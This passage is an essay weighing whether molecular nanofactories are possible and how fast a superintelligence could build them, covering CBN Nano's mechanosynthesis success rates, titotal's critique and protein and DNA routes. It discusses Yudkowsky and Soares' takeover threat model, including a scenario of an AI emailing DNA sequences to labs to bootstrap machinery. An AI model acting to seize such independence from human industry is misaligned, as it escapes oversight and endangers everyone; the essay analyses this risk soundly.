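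### Possible, buildable and better than biology

People who argue about nanotechnology often mix up three claims: that a machine is possible under the laws of physics, that somebody can find a way to build it, and that it would do a particular job at least as well as a bacterium. Each of the first two can be true even if the next is false.

The case that molecular nanotechnology is physically possible is fairly good. Cells prove that molecular machines can exist, the calculation of thermal motion suggests that stiff tools could position atoms accurately, and the experts Open Philanthropy interviewed generally found some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible in principle. But this evidence doesn't establish every speed and efficiency predicted in *Nanosystems*, since a machine that worked at a thousandth of the predicted speed would also be physically possible.

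Whether anyone can build the machines is much less certain, because the first assembler has to be built with tools that are not assemblers. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using ribosomes to make proteins, then using the proteins to make stronger parts, and so on. Drexler proposed a similar route in his letters to Smalley. Jones doubts that anyone could get from soft, wet machinery to hard, dry machinery, because the soft machinery depends on water and the hard machinery has to exclude it. Evolution never took this route, but that is weak evidence against it, since a half-finished assembler arm would be of no use to a bacterium.

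A superintelligence would have the most to contribute here. It could search far more reactions than human chemists have and might find a sequence of machines in which each one can build the next. Yudkowsky and Soares expect tests to delay a superintelligence only a little here too, but the models would still need the experimental checks that the National Research Council's committee asked for. Leaving wide safety margins, as Drexler does, would help a design survive a calculation that is 10 per cent wrong, but not a reaction that produces the wrong molecule.

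Whether molecular factories would outperform biology depends on the task. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can double in about 20 minutes when it has plenty of food, faster than Drexler's factory would copy itself. But a commenter on *The hard limits of hard nanotech* says that *Nanosystems* is mainly about abilities that biology doesn't have, such as making very fast computers. Molecular factories could be excellent at making computer parts and still be worse than algae at spreading across a pond, just as an aircraft flies much faster than a bird and carries far more but can't feed itself or reproduce.

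### What would follow if the machines worked

Open Philanthropy expects that successful atomically precise manufacturing would greatly reduce the cost of many goods and improve computers, materials and medicine. It would probably also make new weapons easier to design and faster and cheaper to produce. This could start an arms race or give small groups abilities that only states have now.

People also worry about machines that copy themselves out of control and use up the living world as raw material. Drexler raised this danger in *Engines of Creation*, but has since said that it could happen only if somebody deliberately designed such machines. He and Chris Phoenix, another advocate of the technology, think that other misuses are more likely and would come sooner. Jones considers such a catastrophe distant and perhaps unlikely.

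Yudkowsky and Soares think the first superintelligence to master this technology could gain a permanent advantage over every rival, including humanity. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could do so, though they say it might find something better. The takeover story in their book leaves out atom-by-atom manufacturing because they think a superintelligence could win without it.

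## Building with single atoms and molecules

Nobody has built the kind of assembler Drexler described, or even one of its moving parts. But experimenters can now make and break single chemical bonds at places they choose, and in 2025 and 2026 one company did this often enough to publish success rates. Those rates give a rough idea of how far the technology is from such an assembler.

### Moving atoms with a sharp tip

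In 1989 Don Eigler, a physicist at IBM, spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms by dragging them across a nickel surface. He used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface and applies a voltage. Electrons cross the gap, and the current falls about tenfold for every tenth of a nanometre the gap widens, so the tip can trace bumps the size of single atoms. Xenon sticks so weakly to other materials that the letters kept their shape only because the nickel was at about 4 kelvins (K), four degrees above absolute zero.

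Sturdier structures need covalent bonds. In 2003 a Japanese group used mechanical force alone to pull one chosen atom out of a silicon surface and later put one back in a hole. They did this by gently pressing the tip of an atomic force microscope, which senses force instead of current, into the surface. A later team wrote the symbol "Si" in 12 silicon atoms on a tin surface by swapping atoms between tip and surface. Foresight Institute's *Mechanosynthesis with AFM as a step toward advanced nanotechnology* says this method was about ten times faster than earlier ones that moved atoms sideways.

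The tip was the weak point in all this work. The chemistry happens at its last few atoms, but experimenters rarely know how those atoms are arranged, and touching the surface can rearrange them. A procedure that works with one tip may therefore fail with another.

### The inverted microscope

CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company owned by the banknote printer Canadian Bank Note, deals with this problem by reversing the usual roles of probe and surface in the microscope. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes the method. The probe is a silicon chip with a pyramid about a fifth of a millimetre tall. Heating the chip to 1,200 degrees Celsius leaves a clean, flat area tens of nanometres across at the top of the pyramid. The surface below holds scattered copies of a tall, narrow molecule. As the chip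 passes over one of these molecules, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and images the chip.

Chemists made the molecules, so the operator knows which atoms are in the tip. When a molecule is used up, the operator moves the chip to a fresh one and continues at the same spot.

The molecule has a rigid cage made mainly of carbon, with a germanium atom at one corner. Three legs attach it to the surface. Two carbon atoms stick up from the germanium, and an iodine atom caps them so that they don't react too early. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used it to put pairs of carbon atoms on the chip.

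1. Hydrogen atoms cover the chip's flat top, which makes it unreactive. The operator removes two of them with pulses of voltage, leaving two silicon atoms that each have an unused bond.
2. Away from that site, the operator raises the voltage until the iodine comes off the molecule and exposes a reactive carbon atom.
3. The operator lines up the molecule with the two silicon atoms and sets the voltage to zero, so that no current can drive the reaction.
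4. The chip moves towards the molecule and back again, and the microscope takes an image. If nothing has changed, the chip goes 0.05 nanometres further on the next try.
5. Once the chip is close enough, the outer carbon bonds to one of the silicon atoms. As the chip pulls away, the bond between the other carbon and the germanium breaks. The pair of carbons tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom.
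6. The operator moves to an unused molecule and takes an image of the result.

Motion drives the reaction, as heat does in ordinary chemistry. Barrera and colleagues calculated that when a similar molecule takes a hydrogen atom from the chip, the energy barrier starts at about 1.2 electronvolts. That is some 3,000 times the typical thermal energy at 4 K, so the hydrogen would never cross by itself. As the chip comes closer, the barrier shrinks and then disappears.

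### What the company reports

The results come from three preprints. The third, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), covers work on bare silicon, without the hydrogen.

| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | 4 K | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place two carbons on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) | Cowie and colleagues |
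| Place a second pair beside the first | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen one pair to a chain of four | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen the other pair as well | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place two carbons on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned molecule | 4 K | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
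| The same at a higher temperature | 77 K | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

The largest carbon pattern is an X made of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. The four-carbon chains are more interesting chemically because they required a new carbon-carbon bond. Nobody had reported that structure on silicon before. Making two chains side by side takes all four carbon steps on hydrogen-covered silicon, and multiplying their success rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing them without a mistake. The last step looks the hardest, perhaps because the molecule can react with the neighbouring chain. But with only 32 attempts, its true success rate could be from about 68 to 93 per cent.

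When the chip pulls away, either the germanium–carbon bond or the silicon–carbon bond must break. Cowie and colleagues calculated their strengths as 5.20 and 5.14 electronvolts, so the silicon–carbon bond should break slightly more easily, leaving the carbon on the molecule. In the laboratory, the germanium–carbon bond nearly always broke instead, which was the result they wanted. The calculated difference was too small to rely on, so an experiment was needed to find out which bond would break.

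On bare silicon the same molecule often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip when it should have left carbon behind, so Blue and colleagues could plan only about five steps ahead before the outcome became too uncertain. They reasoned that a stronger bond inside the molecule would make it remove silicon more consistently, so they replaced the germanium atom with carbon and shortened the legs. Their prediction was right, and the new molecule removed silicon in all 163 attempts. They call the selectivity "perfect", although this result would not be surprising even if the true failure rate were 1 per cent.

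These experiments are evidence against Smalley's view that only something like an enzyme could guide atoms along the right path. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic essay, says they begin to answer the central question in his dispute with Drexler: whether machines could control reactions reliably outside water. But the list of workable reactions Smalley asked for is still far shorter than a factory would need. The company has removed hydrogen and silicon, and has added pairs of carbon atoms to silicon and to other carbon. It has also studied a molecule that could supply a single carbon atom bonded to two hydrogens, according to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by one of its scientists.

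Atoms are much more likely to stay where they are put at low temperatures. Suppose an unwanted rearrangement has to cross an energy barrier of one electronvolt and has ten trillion chances a second to do so, which is typical. It would happen about once every two hours at room temperature and effectively never at 77 K. The pairs of carbon atoms stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 K, but we can't infer much from that about how long they would last at room temperature.

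### Who has checked the results

All three preprints come from one company, which has filed patents on the work and hopes to sell the technology. Blue and colleagues disclose this and say that the underlying data are the company's intellectual property, though academics can request some of them. Cowie and colleagues supply their supplementary information only on request.

There are few outside assessments of the work, and they are mostly favorable. NextBigFuture's *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* is enthusiastic, but its author was an early investor in the company's predecessor. Future Timeline (2026), a technology blog, calls the work a substantial advance over methods in which molecules landed and reacted at random, but notes that it has not been peer reviewed and that applications are distant. The programme of EIPBN (2026), a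 conference on making very small structures, lists mechanosynthesis among its selected talks, so specialists have at least had a chance to ask questions. No other laboratory seems to have repeated the experiments yet.

The images also need interpretation, because this kind of microscope shows where current flows, not which element is where. Cowie and colleagues identified their structures by comparing the images with simulated ones and ruling out alternatives. They had several independent reasons for their identification of the carbon pairs. The case for the four-carbon chains is a little weaker, because the simulated image has a feature that the real one lacks. They attribute this difference to limited resolution.

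### How success rates multiply

A success rate of 93 per cent is impressive for a single reaction but very poor for a production line. If each step succeeds with probability *s*, and failures are independent and never repaired, the chance that *n* steps all succeed is *s*ⁿ. At 93 per cent, that chance is about 52 per cent for nine steps and about 0.07 per cent for a hundred. An even chance of completing a million steps requires a failure rate per step below one in a million.

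A manipulator arm is a useful target between these extremes, since an assembler would need one. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares mention a sketch of such an arm with only 2,596 atoms. Placing them two at a time would take 1,298 steps, and an even chance of a flawless arm would require a failure rate of about one in 1,900 steps. The present rate is about one in 14. A real arm would also contain elements that nobody has yet placed this way.

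Error correction would help more than a modest improvement in the basic reaction. If the operator could detect and fix nine failures out of ten, only 0.7 per cent of steps would leave a permanent mistake, and the chance of a perfect hundred-step structure would rise from 0.07 per cent to about 50 per cent. If the operator could fix 99 failures out of 100, a thousand-step structure would have about the same chance. For a million-step structure to have that chance, repairs could miss only about one failure in 100,000.

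The operator can already detect mistakes by taking an image after every attempt, but repairing them is at a very early stage. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon, an extra atom sometimes came loose and stayed on the surface, and they could pick it up with another molecule. In the carbon experiments, the most common identifiable failure was that the molecule removed a hydrogen atom from next to the target. Undoing that would need a different molecule, one that puts hydrogen back.

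Building in small blocks would help too. Making a 99-step structure in one go, with a 93 per cent success rate per step, would take more than a thousand attempts on average. Making it as 11 blocks of nine steps each, and throwing away the bad blocks, would take about two attempts per block, or roughly 190 steps in all. This assumes that the blocks can be lifted off and joined reliably, which nobody has shown. Living cells similarly destroy misfolded proteins and keep the good ones.

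Speed is a separate problem. Drexler's simplest assembler would have about 20 million atoms. An operator who placed two atoms a minute, without stopping or making a mistake, would need 19 years to build one. The real pace is probably slower because the operator also has to take images. A thousand microscopes could finish in a week if the design could be divided among them, but they would make just as many mistakes per atom. So extra microscopes are mainly useful once the error rate is low, or when the product is many copies of something small.

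Each molecule can also make only one delivery. Building the X of 18 carbon atoms used up at least nine molecules. This is a minor obstacle in a laboratory, where thousands of fresh molecules lie on the surface, but a factory would need a way to reload its tools.

### titotal's case from 2023

titotal, the physicist who objected to Yudkowsky's falling apple, looked into this technology two years before the first of these preprints. titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, was asking whether an AI could soon use it to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky had suggested, and concluded that it probably couldn't.

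Much of titotal's evidence came from the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started in the early 2000s. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, use it to assemble complex structures, and then run many tools in parallel. They expected to finish all three steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030, but nearly everything they published was theoretical.

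titotal goes through one of their papers to show how hard the first step looked even on a computer. The paper proposed a cage-shaped tool with two germanium atoms that would leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The calculations suggested that the pair would bond to the diamond easily. But when the tool pulled away, it took less energy to tear the carbon off again than to leave it behind. In the simulations, the germanium tool failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. Two of these tools would also fuse if they touched. A later paper reported that a better simulation had the germanium tool succeeding every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

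The only experimental team in the collaboration was Philip Moriarty's at Nottingham. He told titotal that they had given up on diamond after ten months because its surface was extraordinarily difficult to image and they couldn't have told whether an attempt had worked. They moved to silicon, where they flipped pairs of atoms back and forth. titotal concluded that the field was "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

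In titotal's view, AI would speed up the work only somewhat over the next decade. Accurate simulations take days or weeks even on supercomputers, and people would still have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain the equipment and work out why the last experiment failed. But titotal explicitly assumed no sudden explosion in machine intelligence, so the argument doesn't cover what a superintelligence could do.

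The 2026 results make some of this out of date. The field was quiet in 2023, but work was continuing. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, Damian Allis, a chemist who works on the company's simulations, had joined its predecessor, Nanofactory Corporation, in 2008, and Canadian Bank Note bought that firm in 2017. titotal wrote that placing a single pair of carbon atoms had turned out to be too hard, but Cowie and colleagues have now done it hundreds of times and built on the result. The theoretical work was useful too. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote the new preprints, and the molecule that places carbon still has a cage with germanium in it.

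Other parts still hold. The new work is on silicon, and titotal had suggested that the collaboration might have got further by studying silicon alongside diamond. Nobody has yet reported placing carbon on diamond this way. CBN's molecules don't fuse with one another because they are fixed to a surface and spaced well apart, but fusing would be a problem again in a crowded factory. The company has done the first step of the collaboration's plan, on a different material, and has begun the second.

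The 60-year estimate depended on the pace of research at the time, which turned out to be faster than outsiders could see. I think the estimate is too uncertain to be much use as evidence either way.

### The route through proteins and DNA

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to begin with biology instead. In an older scenario by Yudkowsky, an AI works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. Someone mixes the proteins, and they form a crude artificial ribosome controlled by sound. The ribosome builds a second stage out of stronger materials, which builds a third stage, which builds diamondoid machinery.

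AlphaFold and companies that sell made-to-order DNA and proteins have made the first two steps nearly routine. The scenario first goes beyond existing technology with the artificial ribosome.

Designing a protein is also different from predicting its shape, because designers start with the job the protein should do and work backwards to a sequence of amino acids. In a common method, one AI program generates a shape that should do the job, another chooses amino acids that should fold into that shape, and a third predicts whether they will. Researchers then order the matching DNA, put it into bacteria and test the protein the bacteria make.

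Protein design worked well in 2025. David Baker's group at the University of Washington and their colleagues designed small proteins that block snake venom toxins and protect mice from otherwise lethal doses. The same group designed enzymes that break ester bonds. An enzyme's atoms have to be in suitable positions at each of the reaction's several stages, so the group used an AI program to check every stage. Another team released BindCraft, a program for designing proteins that stick to a chosen target. Between 10 and 100 per cent of its designs worked, depending on the target, whereas older methods often required testing thousands of designs.

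In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. These viruses copied themselves, but only by using the ribosomes and raw materials of the bacteria they infected.

Companies are now trying to turn such designs into products. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an unsigned digest of nanotechnology news, reported in June that a new company, Skape Bio, would commercialise small designed proteins that act on GPCRs, a family of receptors that a large share of existing drugs target.

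Success rates matter much less for protein design than for building with the microscope, because biology already has the parallel production that mechanosynthesis lacks. If one protein design in ten works, a laboratory can test thirty and keep the best, and bacteria will then make trillions of copies for very little money.

A designed protein is still far from being a programmable factory. Each enzyme does one job, such as breaking esters, whereas a factory has to make different products when it gets different instructions. An enzyme also works on whatever suitable molecule drifts into it, while a factory has to hold a half-finished product, add a part at a specified place and pass the product on to the next station. A protein arm would also shake by more than the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond, as explained in the last section.

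Yudkowsky and Soares reply that proteins can build things that aren't made of protein. Ribosomes make proteins that help to assemble bone, for example, and a cleverer designer might get proteins to build something more precise. Bone does show that soft molecules can produce a hard material. It is weaker evidence that they can build with atomic precision, because the proteins influence where and how the mineral grows but don't position each atom.

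DNA offers more control over position. In DNA origami, hundreds of short strands fold one long strand into a planned shape, and each short strand can carry a molecule to a known spot. But the spots are typically about 6 nanometres apart, some 40 times the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. Brevix lists recent work on folding these shapes faster and with fewer failures, and on designing much larger ones. An earlier issue mentions arrays of reconfigurable DNA robots from late 2025. This is progress towards better scaffolding and simple moving parts.

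The closest thing to a programmable assembler may come from ordinary chemistry. titotal describes a molecular arm, made by a British team, that picks up a cargo molecule, carries it to another site and puts it down when chemists change the acidity of the liquid around it. In 2017 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester programmed such an arm to make any one of four products from the same ingredients by choosing the order in which they added chemicals.

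titotal also asks why a soft biological arm would hold a reactive tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does. It probably wouldn't. Its advantage would be that a flask can hold trillions of arms, and a laboratory can't hold trillions of microscopes. So far nobody has combined the precision of the microscope with the numbers of the flask, and a superintelligence following either route would have to find a way to do it.

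### Months or decades

How soon a superintelligence could build nanofactories depends a good deal on why people have been so slow to develop them. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the engineering seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge", and they don't expect the testing phase to be very long. Critics such as titotal think laboratory work would take up most of the time, and that greater intelligence couldn't shorten it very much.

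CBN's history offers evidence for both sides. The first published removal of a hydrogen atom came about 17 years after Allis joined the predecessor company. During that time people had to invent the molecules, learn to make them, build the microscopes and work out how to clean the chips. Preparing each experiment is also slow. Barrera and colleagues heat a silicon sample in a vacuum for several hours, heat it again to 1,200 degrees, let it cool for at least 20 minutes and then deposit the molecules for about five. Thinking 10,000 times faster would not shorten the time the silicon takes to cool.

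But a better thinker would surely have saved some of those years by having the same ideas sooner. Turning the microscope around needed no new physics. Blue and colleagues started with a molecule that removed silicon erratically and, mainly by changing a single atom, got one that removed it every time. A superintelligence might have started with the second molecule. It could also plan experiments for hundreds of microscopes at once, if it had them. People made the 2026 advances with little visible help from AI. The only use of AI that Blue and colleagues acknowledge is asking Microsoft's Copilot to imitate peer reviewers.

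Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay the company spent thinking and how much it spent waiting. Even if a superintelligence could have avoided nine-tenths of the delay, nearly two years would remain, and that time would produce only a few reactions on silicon. Later stages might go faster, because better tools help to build still better ones, or slower, because larger structures can fail in more ways. The Nanofactory Collaboration says that the first known attempt to describe a complete experimental route to a nanofactory appeared only in 2025. A first plan for such a project is unlikely to work in the laboratory without changes.

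My guess is that anything like Drexler's factories would probably take years rather than months, even with a superintelligence in charge, unless it also had a very large number of automated laboratories. I'm not confident in this, because there may be a shortcut through biology that people haven't thought of.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book", and the AI in the book wins without it. But for many years nanotechnology was Yudkowsky's standard example of how a superintelligence could quickly become independent of human industry. If it turned out to need decades of laboratory work, people should be somewhat less confident that a takeover would be quick, though this wouldn't rule one out. People would have much more time to notice what an AI was doing if it had to rely on ordinary factories, power stations and human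 workers for ten years.
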